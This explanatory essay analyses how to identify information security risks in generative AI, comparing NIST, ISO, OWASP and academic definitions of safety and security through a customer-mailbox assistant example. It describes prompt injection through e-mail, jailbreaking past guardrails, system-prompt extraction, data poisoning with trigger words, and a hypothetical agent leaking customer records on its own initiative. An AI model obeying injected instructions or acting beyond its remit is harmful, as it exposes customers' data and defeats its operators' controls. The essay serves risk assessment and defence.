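# Information security in the identification of generative AI risks

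## What an information security risk is, and what it means to identify one

Information security protects information, and the systems that hold it, against disclosure, tampering and loss of access. Generative AI systems, which produce text, images or code in response to requests, need that protection as much as any other software. They also keep information in unfamiliar places and act on instructions in ordinary language, which almost anybody can write. An organisation that plans to use one has to start by listing what could go wrong, a step risk managers call risk identification.

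A company might put an AI assistant in charge of its customer service mailbox. The assistant reads incoming e-mail, looks up customer records and can send replies without staff approval. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue a given text. The model stores what it has learned as numbers called weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. The texts it learned from are its training data. Most are pages from the public web, but the company may also have fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on a smaller collection, such as old correspondence with customers.

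The company has built the rest of the assistant around the model. It has written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every input and states, for example, which refunds the assistant may offer. A search program retrieves passages from the returns policy and product manuals, and the model receives these retrieved documents with the e-mail and the customer's record. Everything in the model's input at a given moment is its context. The model can also call two functions, known as tools, one to query the customer database and one to send mail. Because these tools let it act as well as write, the assistant counts as an agent. Logs keep a copy of the inputs and outputs. The model runs on an outside provider's computers, so every e-mail travels there and back.

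Such a division of labour is common. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that several organisations often share the work of collecting data, training a model, deploying it and building applications on it, more so in generative AI than in older predictive AI. The company with the mailbox therefore has to list risks that begin in places it cannot inspect.

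### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security set out three properties that security should provide. Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", including for personal and proprietary information. The assistant breaches it when it gives one customer another customer's address. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and it includes authenticity. It fails if somebody tampers with the stored returns policy and the assistant then promises refunds that nobody at the company approved. Availability means timely and reliable access, and it fails when the provider has an outage and emails in the mailbox go unanswered.

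Writers on attacks against AI broaden these definitions. For Vassilev and colleagues, an integrity violation is any interference that makes a system work against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants. If a stranger talks a company's assistant into recommending a competitor, the assistant has lost its integrity in this sense, even though no stored record has changed. They also add a fourth attacker goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's output. This goal fits the legal definitions badly, because a person who coaxes the assistant into drafting a fraudulent letter has not seen a secret, altered a record or kept anyone else from using the service. Whether such misuse is a matter of security or safety is part of a wider dispute over the boundary between them.

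### From assets and threats to a list of risks

An asset is anything of value that needs protection. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which predates generative AI, uses the term broadly enough to include an organisation's reputation. The example company's customer records are an obvious asset. The power to send mail in the company's name is also an asset, but it is easier to overlook because it is not information. The weights are an asset of the provider, not of the company.

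A threat is a possible event that would damage an asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST's 2012 guide lists human error, equipment failure and natural disaster as sources of threats, alongside hostile attack. In its example, a server could go offline because of a flood of malicious traffic, a disloyal administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. Vassilev and colleagues use a narrower scope, which excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary. The scope affects which risks an assessor identifies. If a programming error made the assistant attach the wrong customer's record to a reply, that would be a security risk under the NIST guide, but an assessor who worked only from a taxonomy of attacks would miss it. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat do its damage, such as a mail tool that accepts any recipient.

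The term *hazard* comes from safety engineering. Electropedia's *hazard* (2013), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as a "potential source of harm" and includes electric shock and drowning among its examples. The harm need not be intentional. The assistant's model sometimes states falsehoods with confidence, which is a hazard because a customer may follow wrong advice about a faulty appliance and get hurt. Safety and security engineers can use different terms for the same fact. No one at the company reads the assistant's replies before they are sent, which a safety engineer would call a hazard and a security engineer would call a vulnerability.

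The 2012 guide treats risk as a measure, typically a function of how likely an event is and how much damage it would do. The IEC vocabulary likewise combines the probability of harm with its severity. They differ on the event, since the guide defines information security risks as those that arise from the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The guide prescribes no formula for combining likelihood and damage. For threats from an adversary, it uses two likelihoods, that somebody will try and that the attempt will do harm. An organisation may take the higher of the two, the lower or a weighted average, provided it makes the rule explicit.

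Identifying a risk does not involve that arithmetic. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk identification as the "process of finding, recognizing and describing risks", a definition quoted among other official ones in Fraunhofer's *Risk Identification*. The process covers the sources of a risk, the events, their causes and their potential consequences. The evidence can be historical data, theoretical analysis, expert opinion or the needs of the people the system affects. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) places identification first within risk assessment, before analysis and evaluation, and treats choosing remedies as a further step. NIST's guide divides the work in much the same way.

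An identified risk for the assistant might be that a stranger sends an e-mail containing text that the model treats as an instruction, and the model looks up another customer's record and e-mails it to the stranger. The cause is that the model cannot reliably distinguish the company's instructions from a correspondent's, and the consequence is the disclosure of personal data. This description is an entry for a risk register, the written list of identified risks. Estimating the risk means judging how often this will happen and how much harm it will do. Treatment might mean requiring a staff member to approve each reply, or restricting the lookup tool to the sender's own record.

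The separation is useful in practice because an assessor who leaves out an entry that seems far-fetched has made an estimate without recording it, and nobody can check it afterwards. Under NIST's guidance, when assessors find no vulnerability that a threat could exploit, they can move the threat to the end of the table, or to a separate one, and keep it for later assessments. This is especially useful for AI systems, because a new tool or model version can quickly introduce the missing vulnerability.

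According to the guide, an analysis can start from threats, from assets and their loss, or from vulnerabilities. Starting from threats, the company would ask who might want to abuse the mailbox and how. Starting from assets, it would ask what would happen if the customer records got out, whoever was responsible. Starting from vulnerabilities, it would ask what the mail tool's weakness makes possible. Assessors who start in different places may well end up with different lists of risks. The guide also warns that risk assessments are often imprecise and depend on the skill of the people who carry them out.

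### The two halves of NIST's entry

The Generative AI Profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (July 2024) lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The ninth, Information Security, has two parts. The first is "lowered barriers for offensive cyber capabilities", since a model can help someone find and exploit weaknesses in other people's systems, or produce malware and phishing mail. The second is an "increased attack surface for targeted cyberattacks". The attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can reach or influence a system. According to the entry, such attacks may compromise the system's availability, or the confidentiality or integrity of training data, code or weights.

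So the AI system is the attacker's tool in one half and the target in the other. Criminals can use some other model to write more convincing mail to the staff of the company with the mailbox, whether or not the company ever installs an assistant, so that risk belongs in its general security register. Installing the assistant, however, enlarges the company's attack surface. The following sections mostly cover this second half, AI systems as targets.

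Other sources divide the subject in the same way. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, a database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks, lists attacks on AI systems under privacy and security, and cyberattacks that people carry out with AI under malicious actors. NIST is also preparing a separate cybersecurity profile for AI and issued a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 (NIST, 2025). The project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, gives the scope as both the cybersecurity of AI and AI for cybersecurity (the page now writes "SI" for AI). The public comment period has closed, and NIST is reviewing the comments.

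The 2024 entry is thin as a checklist. It lists training data, code and weights as the things whose confidentiality and integrity are at stake. In the example, the provider holds the weights and most of the training data, and the entry omits the assets the company would miss first, which are its customer records and its ability to send mail. A longer discussion later in the Profile partly makes up for this by noting that researchers have used prompt injection, explained below, to steal proprietary data and run malicious code remotely. Leaks of personal data are covered in a separate privacy entry. The Profile also covers only risks for which evidence existed when it was written, and it sets aside speculative risks from more advanced systems. That rule is defensible for a public document, but an assessor who copies the list will leave out any risks for which evidence emerged only after mid-2024.

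### Four routes by which data leak

People who worry that an AI system will "leak data" may have any of four different events in mind.

One risk is that a model, given the right prompt, can reproduce passages it memorised from its training data. According to NIST, memorisation may add to the privacy risk even for data that occur in only a few training samples. Vassilev and colleagues add that an attacker who already knows part of a passage can extract more of it, and that larger models are more prone to exact reproduction. If the company never fine-tuned the model on its own correspondence, its customers' letters cannot leak this way unless they reached the provider's training data by other means. If it did, removing a letter from the model is much harder than deleting a record from a database. The only exact method is to retrain the model, wholly or from an earlier saved state. Methods that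 need less computation adjust the weights and give weaker guarantees.

A model can leak material in its context even if it never trained on that material. The context can include the system prompt, retrieved documents and a customer record the assistant has just looked up. Vassilev and colleagues report that a user can sometimes obtain database rows word for word just by asking for them, even where the designer meant the model only to summarise them. With certain models and datasets, a small set of fixed questions recovered more than 60% of system prompts. The company can guard against such leaks by keeping out of the context anything the user has no right to see.

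Users also give data to providers, as when an employee pastes a contract into a public chatbot or the assistant routinely passes on each customer's e-mail. This involves no attack, and the software works as designed. Whether it breaches confidentiality depends on what the customers and the company authorised, and so on contracts and settings: how long the provider keeps the text, which of its staff can read it, and whether it trains later models on it. If the provider does train on the text, a model may memorise it and eventually reproduce it. An assessor who looks only for attackers will miss this route, but the 2012 guide does tell assessors to look for vulnerabilities in external service providers as well as in their own systems.

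The remaining route is an ordinary breach. Someone steals a password, or an administrator leaves a database open to the internet, which exposes the logs. The breach does not involve the model, and the safeguards are the same as for any other system. However, the assistant increases how much an attacker can gain, because its logs gather customers' letters, extracts from their records and the replies in one place.

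Inference doesn't fit easily with any of the four. The Profile warns that a model may correctly infer something sensitive about a person by combining scattered facts that don't reveal it individually. Someone then learns what the person wished to keep private, even though no stored data has leaked. The MIT database puts leaks and inference in a single category.

### Four attacks and the access they need

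Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by what the attacker controls, which may be some of the training data, the queries sent to the model, outside material the model reads while it runs, or the model's parameters. This is a convenient starting point for an assessor, since it is usually easier to find out who has which kind of access than to guess what they intend.

Model extraction requires only the ability to query a model. The attacker asks it many questions and uses the answers to recover some of its parameters or build a copy that behaves like it. Vassilev and colleagues use the term only for extracting details of a model's architecture and parameters, but others also use it for copying a model's behaviour.

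Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. It works because a language model receives instructions and data together, as one run of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types a command into a form and the database executes it. The injection is indirect when it arrives in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the victim is then often the system's own user. An assistant that answers e-mail blurs the distinction between direct and indirect injection, because the sender is both a stranger and the person the assistant serves. The distinction hardly matters for the register, since anyone who knows the company's e-mail address has the access needed for the attack.

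Jailbreaking means prompting a model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. The jailbreaker is usually the user, and the harm may fall on people who have no connection with the system. Both techniques work through the text a model reads, so *prompt abuse* is a useful name for the two together.

In data poisoning, which happens earlier, the attacker tampers with training data to change how the resulting model behaves, perhaps only when a particular word or phrase appears in the input. Developers gather text from so many websites that an attacker may be able to buy an expired domain listed in a dataset and replace its content. The company with the mailbox could not detect this by inspecting its own systems, but it can still record the risk and note that the provider is the one to ask about it.

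## How security risks differ from safety risks: the conceptual arguments

If an AI assistant sends one customer's address to another customer, some people will call it a security failure and others a safety failure. This disagreement predates generative AI. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, compared the definitions used in power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps between them. Cisco (2025), in its risk framework, found that researchers, policymakers and practitioners still define "AI security" and "AI safety" inconsistently. The choice of definition matters for a risk register because it tends to determine which specialists search for risks and what they look for.

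### Direction of harm and intent

One way to distinguish safety from security is by the direction of harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines safety as preventing a system from harming its environment, including people, nature and property, and security as preventing agents or conditions in the environment from harming the system. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes nearly the same distinction. So does an older engineering paper, *Towards Experimental Assessment of Security Threats*, which separates the two by how the system interacts with its environment.

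Khlaaf describes the dangers to a system as "often" adversarial, whereas Qi and colleagues write of malicious external actors, in effect adding intent to the criterion. This difference matters when the harm is accidental. If a storm cuts the power to the provider's computers and the company's mailbox goes unanswered, the environment has harmed the system, so this is a security event for Khlaaf and under NIST's 2012 guide, but not for Qi and colleagues.

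In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) sort risks by intent alone. They define an AI system as safe if it avoids causing unintended harm to people, environments or institutions. They define it as secure if it withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations and so preserves confidentiality, integrity and availability. The attacker may be an insider or an outsider.

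The main example comes from networking. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line, and the noise may corrupt it. To let Bob detect corruption, Alice uses a public formula to compute a short number, called a checksum, from the message and sends both. Bob applies the same formula to the message he receives and compares the result with the checksum he received. This works against noise but fails against Eve, who intercepts the message, changes it and computes a new checksum for the altered text. Alice therefore needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key as well as on the message. Without the key, Eve cannot produce a code that matches the altered text.

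This is a good argument for the criterion, because almost nothing but intent changes between the two cases. Bob receives a corrupted message either way, yet a protection that is adequate against noise fails against Eve. It is a weaker argument for listing the risks separately, because the authentication code would also detect random noise, so an engineer who had planned for Eve would have dealt with the accident too. Menon and Vidalis, who write about safety-critical systems in general, also distinguish security from safety by intent. They add that the two fields use different techniques to assess threats and different criteria for accepting a risk.

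However, intent is hard to use when identifying risks, because an assessor is describing events that have not happened yet and often cannot tell who, if anyone, will cause them. For example, a misdirected e-mail might come from a bug or an attack, and the two register entries would differ only in the cause.

Cisco uses neither criterion for safety, which it defines as ethical, reliable, fair and transparent behaviour in line with human values. It defines security as confidentiality, integrity and availability, plus accountability. Khlaaf had already objected to safety definitions of this kind, arguing that what people want from a system belongs among its requirements, and that a system can meet its requirements and still do harm. In Khlaaf's example, a self-driving car is required to move into the right lane for a turn, but a separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary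 if other road users would then have to brake or swerve sharply. The mailbox assistant could likewise follow an instruction to keep refunds low and talk a customer into keeping a faulty heater.

### What each discipline protects, and from whom

Qi and colleagues compare what the two disciplines protect, their threat models (assumptions about who or what causes harm), how they frame the problem, and how governments and courts treat them.

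Qi and colleagues apply the difference in what is protected to a dispute about jailbreaking. Critics see little reason to worry about a jailbroken chatbot explaining how to build a bomb, because the explanation is too naive to be of practical use. If the only concern is harm to the public, the critics have a point. But the guardrail, meaning the training and filters that make a model refuse certain requests, is part of the system, and a user who gets past it has broken that part even if the answer is useless. Qi and colleagues want researchers to study this breach as a problem in its own right, because the guardrails of more capable models will have to prevent more dangerous outputs. By the same reasoning, a register should have an entry for users who bypass the guardrail before anybody has shown that serious damage follows.

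Safety researchers have mostly assumed that harm is accidental, caused for example by a badly specified goal or by conditions unlike those in the training data, while security researchers assume an attacker. Qi and colleagues think that people who overlook this difference misjudge safety training, in which developers fine-tune models to decline harmful requests. This training reduces accidental harm, but attackers have repeatedly bypassed it in experiments, and some observers wrongly conclude that it does not work. Assessors should therefore consider ordinary use and attacks separately.

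Many people type provocations into a chatbot out of curiosity or for amusement, so they are neither clearly innocent nor clearly hostile. Qi and colleagues place the 2016 failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in this grey area.

### Expected loss and worst-case loss

The difference in how the two disciplines frame problems is easiest to see in symbols. Let *d* stand for a design, *x* for an input, and *L*(*d*, *x*) for the loss when a system of that design receives that input. In ordinary use, input *x* arrives with probability *p*(*x*). Safety work looks for the design with the smallest expected loss:

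minimise over *d*: Σ *p*(*x*) · *L*(*d*, *x*), summed over all inputs *x*

An attacker does not pick inputs at random. If *A* is the set of inputs that the attacker is able to send, security work looks for the design whose worst case is least bad:

minimise over *d*: max *L*(*d*, *x*), taken over all *x* in *A*

The second expression, unlike the first, does not include probabilities. An input that almost never occurs adds little to the sum, but it sets the maximum if it does the most damage. Qi and colleagues point out that a failure that happens by accident once in a million times may happen every time for an attacker who controls what triggers it.

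Suppose the company's assistant receives 20,000 e-mails a day, and one in 100,000 contains an odd combination of words that makes the assistant attach another customer's record to its reply. By chance, this happens 20,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.2 times a day, or about once every five days. If each disclosure costs the company €500, the expected loss is €100 a day. If an attacker finds one of these e-mails and sends it 1,000 times in a day, and each copy makes the assistant disclose a different record, the company loses €500,000 that day, which is 5,000 times the expected daily loss.

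Finding a trigger by random trial and error would take about 100,000 e-mails, which is five days of the company's normal traffic, so somebody ought to notice. An attacker who can rent the same model from the same provider may be able to do part of the search where the company cannot see it.

The two measures also lead to different remedies. A better model that makes the mistake on only one e-mail in a million would cut the expected loss from €100 to €10 a day, but an attacker who has found a trigger that still works could do as much damage as before. A limit of ten replies a day to any one address would do almost nothing about accidents, which rarely affect the same address repeatedly, but it would hold the attacker to ten records, or €5,000, per address per day. The attacker may then open more addresses, and the company would have to revise its defence. Qi and colleagues call security dynamic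 for this reason. They also observe that security evaluation is closer to pass or fail, because researchers largely dismiss a defence once a single attack designed to get around it succeeds.

Sometimes a designer cannot improve both worst-case and ordinary performance. Adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs meant to fool it, can improve the worst-case results but reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-generated text, pose a similar problem. Perfect detection may be impossible because a determined person can reword the text until the mark disappears. Qi and colleagues point out that watermarks are still useful where nobody is trying to remove them.

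Ladkin (2017), in *The Notion of Security Risk*, takes the argument further and holds that probability is the wrong notion for security altogether. Ladkin describes five levels on the way from a flaw to harm:

1. The flaw exists, but nobody knows of it.
2. Somebody knows of it, but not which state of the system makes it harmful.
3. Somebody knows the state, but not how to bring it about.
4. Somebody has a working exploit, a means of bringing it about.
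5. Somebody has installed the exploit in the system.

Chance determines how often harm occurs on the first three levels, but from the fourth level on, harm depends on whether someone with the motive and access decides to act. Ladkin asks what probability an engineer could assign to such a person having just argued with a lover and wanting to do damage. In another example, an electrical protection device malfunctions about once a year, and the safety analysis allows for this. An intruder who reprograms the device after each repair raises the rate to once a day. Ladkin would therefore rate a security risk by its severity and the barriers remaining between the flaw and the harm, without considering likelihood.

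Few companies will accept Ladkin's argument in full, because they have to decide which attacks to spend money defending against, and NIST's 2012 guide does include the likelihood that somebody will attempt an attack. But the argument is sound for identifying risks, and it gives an assessor good reason not to leave an attack off the list merely because the fault behind it is rare.

The two formulas also differ less in practice than on paper. No design would be acceptable if the maximum were taken over every conceivable input, so a security engineer has to decide what belongs in *A*, partly by judging what is likely. Safety engineers often use the worst outcome of a hazard as its severity, because they cannot average the loss over all possible outcomes. The expected loss is also only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. Khlaaf argues that software fails systematically, because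 of design faults, whereas hardware parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure, and that nobody can yet quantify the novel failures of machine-learning models in the same way. If that is right, the expected loss of a generative AI system is often a guess too.

### Governance and liability

In established industries, safety and security often have separate rules and separate experts. Qi and colleagues give the example of aviation, where safety governance enforces standards for aircraft and procedures for operating them, while security governance deals with passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors. The United States often found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques with other countries than nuclear security techniques, because sharing security techniques could expose weaknesses in its own systems.

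Research funding for AI has followed the same division. A US National Science Foundation (NSF) programme on safe learning systems excluded work on securing them against adversaries, while the defence research agency DARPA ran a programme on that topic. A research group that looked only at the NSF programme would have had little reason to think about attackers.

Liability may also differ, although Qi and colleagues stress that US law on AI is unsettled. A company that installed no guardrails could be liable if its model failed and caused harm. If it followed best practice and users deliberately bypassed the guardrails, a court might find that the users' act had broken the causal link between the company and the harm. The company could also argue that there is no settled industry standard for resisting such attacks. Assessors should therefore record whether an entry involves a deliberate bypass,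 even if they do not care whether the risk is labelled security or safety.

### Five hard cases

The two criteria give the same result in easy cases. Under both, a chatbot that invents a drug dose is a safety matter and a burglar who copies a customer database is a security matter. The table applies both criteria to five harder cases. The stolen model has two rows because the theft and the later use have to be classified separately. The last column shows which of the three classic security properties somebody has lost.

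| Case | By direction of harm | By intent | Property lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks the assistant and has it draft a fraudulent letter | Security for the guardrail, safety for the letter's victim | Security | Integrity, in the broad sense |
| A model gives out a memorised phone number with no attacker involved | Safety | Safety | Confidentiality |
| An employee pastes source code into a public chatbot | Depends on where the system ends | Not security, and a poor fit for safety | Confidentiality |
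| A thief copies a model's weights | Security | Security | Confidentiality |
| The thief runs the copy without safeguards and harms other people | Safety | Security | No further loss |
| An agent discloses customer records on its own initiative | Safety, if the customers count as surroundings | Safety | Confidentiality |

Lin and colleagues classify jailbreaking under security, but judged by the direction of harm, it involves two events: somebody breaks the guardrail, and the output then harms somebody else. Classifying it by intent is also difficult, because logs do not record whether the user was only curious. The term "red teaming" is similarly ambiguous. In cybersecurity, it means a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one. AI developers use it for probing a model for harmful outputs, which Khlaaf considers an exploration of safety.

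The phone number is more troubling because the two criteria agree and the result still looks wrong. Nobody attacked the model, and the harm went outwards to the person whose number it was. Under either criterion, an assessor would therefore have to take a disclosure of personal data, one of the most traditional information security concerns, off the security list. If an attacker had extracted the number, both Qi and colleagues and Lin and colleagues would have classed it as a security failure, even though the model, the number and the victim were the same. Khlaaf treats privacy as an area where safety and security overlap, which is a fair description but leaves open who should look for the risk.

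How to classify the pasted source code depends largely on what counts as "the system". Someone assessing the chatbot will find nothing wrong, but someone assessing the company's information systems will find that confidential material has left the company. The employee meant no harm, so this is not a security issue under the intent criterion. Yet it does not clearly fit the corresponding definition of safety either, because that definition concerns harm that an AI system causes, and the chatbot only received text. Qi and colleagues mention that a provider with access to the server logs may itself act as an adversary. The case would become a security issue again only if the provider did so.

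The criteria give conflicting results for the use of a stolen model. It is a safety matter by the direction of harm, because it harms outsiders, but a security matter by intent, because a person uses the model deliberately. An ordinary register entry has room for a cause and a consequence, so the provider can record the theft as the event and the harm to others as its consequence without choosing one label for the whole risk.

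Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives under safety, and an agent that sends out records nobody asked for seems to belong there. But it makes no difference to the customers whether a program or a disloyal employee sent their records. Lin and colleagues count malicious insiders as adversaries, but their definitions leave open whether a model could be one. An investigator may also need the logs to classify the event, because if the agent acted on an instruction that somebody had hidden in an e-mail, it was a prompt injection and belongs under security.

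Three of the five cases involve a loss of confidentiality but no attacker. An assessor who starts from assets can list all three without having to decide whether each is a security risk or a safety risk.

### Whether a safety assessment can contain threats

Khlaaf offers a way to avoid the troublesome boundary between security and safety by running a single assessment. An event that damages confidentiality, integrity or availability can also lead a system to cause harm, so a threat can count as one type of hazard. Where harm is the main concern, a safety assessment can often contain a threat model.

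For the company with the mailbox, the hazard might be that the assistant gives dangerous advice about an appliance. The model could invent the advice, take it from an outdated manual, or take it from a manual that somebody has tampered with. An ordinary safety analysis would identify the first two causes. Threat modelling identifies the third, which is recorded under the same hazard. Safety engineers already call this security-informed safety.

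Khlaaf thinks security methods work less well for safety than safety methods do for security. Threat modelling aims to protect a system from its environment, so it is a poor tool for finding the harm a system does when nobody interferes with it. Khlaaf also criticises the scoring schemes that security teams use to rank vulnerabilities, because the scores are subjective and rate individual weaknesses without modelling the threats to the design as a whole.

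To make the search for hazards systematic, Khlaaf adapts the operational design domain, which is used in automated driving to describe the conditions under which a system should work properly. Khlaaf's version for AI has categories for the application, the people involved, the attack surface, legally protected characteristics and the organisation's assets. Assessors have to consider every category, even one in which they see no risk. They therefore always have to consider security, because the assets category covers the assets' confidentiality, integrity and availability.

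That guarantee is necessary because a search that starts from harm to other people can easily miss losses that fall on the owner. For example, no customer is harmed if a competitor copies the assistant's system prompt. Khlaaf's broad notion of harm covers this case because it includes harm to assets, but an assessor still has to remember to look for it.

Qi and colleagues do not insist on any particular definition, but they want risk management to name both safety and security explicitly, because they doubt people will remember that one term covers both. If academics call for "AI safety" regulation and assume the term includes security, policymakers who are used to separating the two may write rules that leave security out. Something similar happened with medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration already required manufacturers to manage safety risks, yet in 2014 it had to issue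 guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and legislation followed in 2022.

Qi and colleagues also counted words in the technical report on one large language model, where "safety" occurs 299 times and "security" five times, never in the sense of AI security. This is weak evidence, since a report can discuss attacks without using the word. The medical case is stronger evidence, but it shows only that an existing safety framework did not by itself ensure that security was covered. It does not refute Khlaaf, whose argument concerns what a well-made safety assessment can contain. The two positions are reasonably compatible, since an organisation can run one assessment, provided that its terms of reference mention security by name.

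### A broad "safety", and a word that means both

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the kind of broad definition of safety that worries Qi and colleagues. It defines a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". Its glossary defines security as resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of the model's source code.

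Lin and colleagues had criticised the same breadth in the 2025 edition. They accept a wide sense of "safety" in public debate and high-level policy, but believe it makes it harder to match techniques to risks. The 2026 edition keeps the wide sense, but its definitions are clear. It applies the criterion of direction fairly strictly, so harm that goes outwards is a matter of safety, whether or not anyone intends it, and interference that comes inwards is a matter of security. Lin and colleagues' objection amounts to a preference for intent as the criterion. Deliberate misuse of a model therefore falls under safety in the *International AI Safety Report* and under security in their paper.

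The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with national security and criminal misuse at the centre of its work. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, takes the renaming as proof that "safety" and "security" are not interchangeable in English. The new name fits the intent criterion better than the direction criterion, under which much criminal misuse would still be a matter of safety.

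The renaming is hard to express in Chinese, because *anquan* means both safety and security. Qi and colleagues note, in connection with nuclear negotiations, that the Russian *bezopasnost* also has both meanings. Zhao proposes that Chinese engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, a word associated with guarding and protection, for security. Laws and standards would keep their official titles, and authors would add the new term beside those titles.

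Zhao's best example of the problem with using one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security is a self-driving car. Its makers argue that they have countered every hazard they identified. An attacker then bypasses the check on software updates and installs one that changes how the car perceives the road. This security threat defeats the safety argument. If the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, and not ask for a threat model or evidence that the update check works. Zhao gives no figures on how often reviewers make this mistake, so the example shows only that it is possible.

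Zhao defends the distinction between safety and security against the objection that the two are too entangled to separate. Zhao argues that medicine distinguishes causes from symptoms although they are entangled too, and that engineers can study how two things affect each other only once they can tell them apart. Safety measures can also create security vulnerabilities, as when an intruder gets in using an emergency maintenance password. Zhao favours having safety and security teams work separately and exchange findings at agreed points, so that the safety team would have to tell the security team about such a password.

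## What published lists of AI risks say about security

Government agencies, professional bodies and researchers publish lists of AI risks, so an assessor does not have to think of every risk unaided. The lists are particularly useful to a company that is installing its first AI assistant and has no experience to draw on. Each list records what experts or officials thought worth including for their intended readers at the time. The lists are rarely evidence of how often a risk occurs or how much damage it does, because few compilers had data on either. Compilers also disagree about the boundary between safety and security, so a reader who looks only under "security" will miss some security risks.

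### Security in NIST's twelve entries

NIST's Generative AI Profile of 2024 has an entry called Information Security, but it puts several security risks under other headings.

NIST puts the disclosure of memorised training data under Data Privacy, along with developers' failure to disclose whose data they trained on. It puts exposed trade secrets under Intellectual Property, with copyright infringement. It defines jailbreaking under Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content, since a jailbreak is one way to obtain such content, and does not use the word in its longer discussion of Information Security. A separate entry, Value Chain and Component Integration, covers datasets, models and software libraries that a developer took from suppliers without vetting them properly.

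Two risks are harder still to find. Under Harmful Bias or Homogenization, NIST warns that a model that many systems depend on can become a single point of failure. That is an availability risk, but a security engineer has little reason to read an entry about bias. Human-AI Configuration includes automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to automated systems. If the company with the mailbox requires a staff member to approve every reply, the safeguard works only if that person still reads the replies after approving several hundred harmless ones.

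Other terms in the list suggest a security risk where NIST is discussing something else. Integrity is one of the three classic security properties, but NIST uses "Information Integrity" to mean the trustworthiness of information in public circulation, and the entry is mostly about misinformation and propaganda. A competitor can copy a model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, but NIST mentions the technique under Environmental Impacts as a possible way to save energy.

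The way NIST labels risks partly explains why its Profile gives security less attention. NIST names each risk after its outcome, its object or its source, and these overlap. For example, jailbreaking is a source of harm, while violent text is an outcome. Another likely reason is that the public working group that advised NIST concentrated on governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure, which are the four subjects that the Profile's suggested actions mainly address.

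Each entry has labels for the qualities of trustworthy AI that the risk threatens, and an assessor could use these as a rough index. The label "Secure and Resilient" is on Data Privacy and Dangerous Content as well as Information Security, but not on Intellectual Property or Homogenization. An assessor who searched by that label would therefore miss the trade secrets and the single point of failure in those two entries.

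A footnote could further mislead a hurried reader. In it, NIST suggests one possible way to sort the twelve risks into technical malfunctions, misuse by humans and risks to society. It lists Data Privacy in all three groups but Information Security only under misuse. Treating security as misuse fits the view that security is about intent, but it fits poorly with NIST's 2012 guide, which also counts accidents as threats. If the company gave malfunctions to its engineers and misuse to its security team, the engineers would get jailbreaking, because Dangerous Content counts as a malfunction. They would also get suppliers, while trade secrets would go to whoever handles risks to society. NIST does add that some risks cut across the groups.

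If the company read only the Information Security entry, it would probably list strangers who plant instructions in e-mails, criminals who write phishing mail with AI, and tampering with the provider's training data. It would have no reason to consider whether the model might reproduce customers' old letters, whether the system prompt contains trade secrets, or whether a customer might jailbreak the assistant into writing threats under the company's name. It would also overlook the provider's own suppliers and the possibility of an outage that hits every business using the same model. The company can avoid these gaps by reading NIST's short definitions of all twelve risks, which fill about two pages.

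### Attacks, weaknesses, techniques and duties

Other compilers list different kinds of thing, which makes their lists awkward to compare but useful to combine.

NIST's attack taxonomy of March 2025 (AI 100-2 E2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, which can be availability breakdown, integrity violation, privacy compromise or misuse enablement. Supply chain attacks have a separate heading. Vassilev and colleagues' index for generative AI has 20 lines but only 13 different attacks, because they list an attack under every goal it can serve. Prompt injection appears under all four. In the example company, a hostile e-mail might stall the assistant, or make it promise an unauthorised refund, send out someone else's record or draft a fraudulent letter. Because prompt injection is a cause, a risk register needs an entry for each of its consequences, and the entries may well have different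 owners.

The index also lists "compromising connected resources", which suits a company worried about its customer database and mail tool better than anything in the Profile's security entry. However, model extraction appears only in the half on predictive AI, so someone assessing a generative system would miss it if they read only the half on generative AI.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks risks for people who build and protect software. OWASP (2026) released the latest edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, meaning applications built on large language models, in August 2026. SC Media, a security trade outlet, gives the order:

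1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

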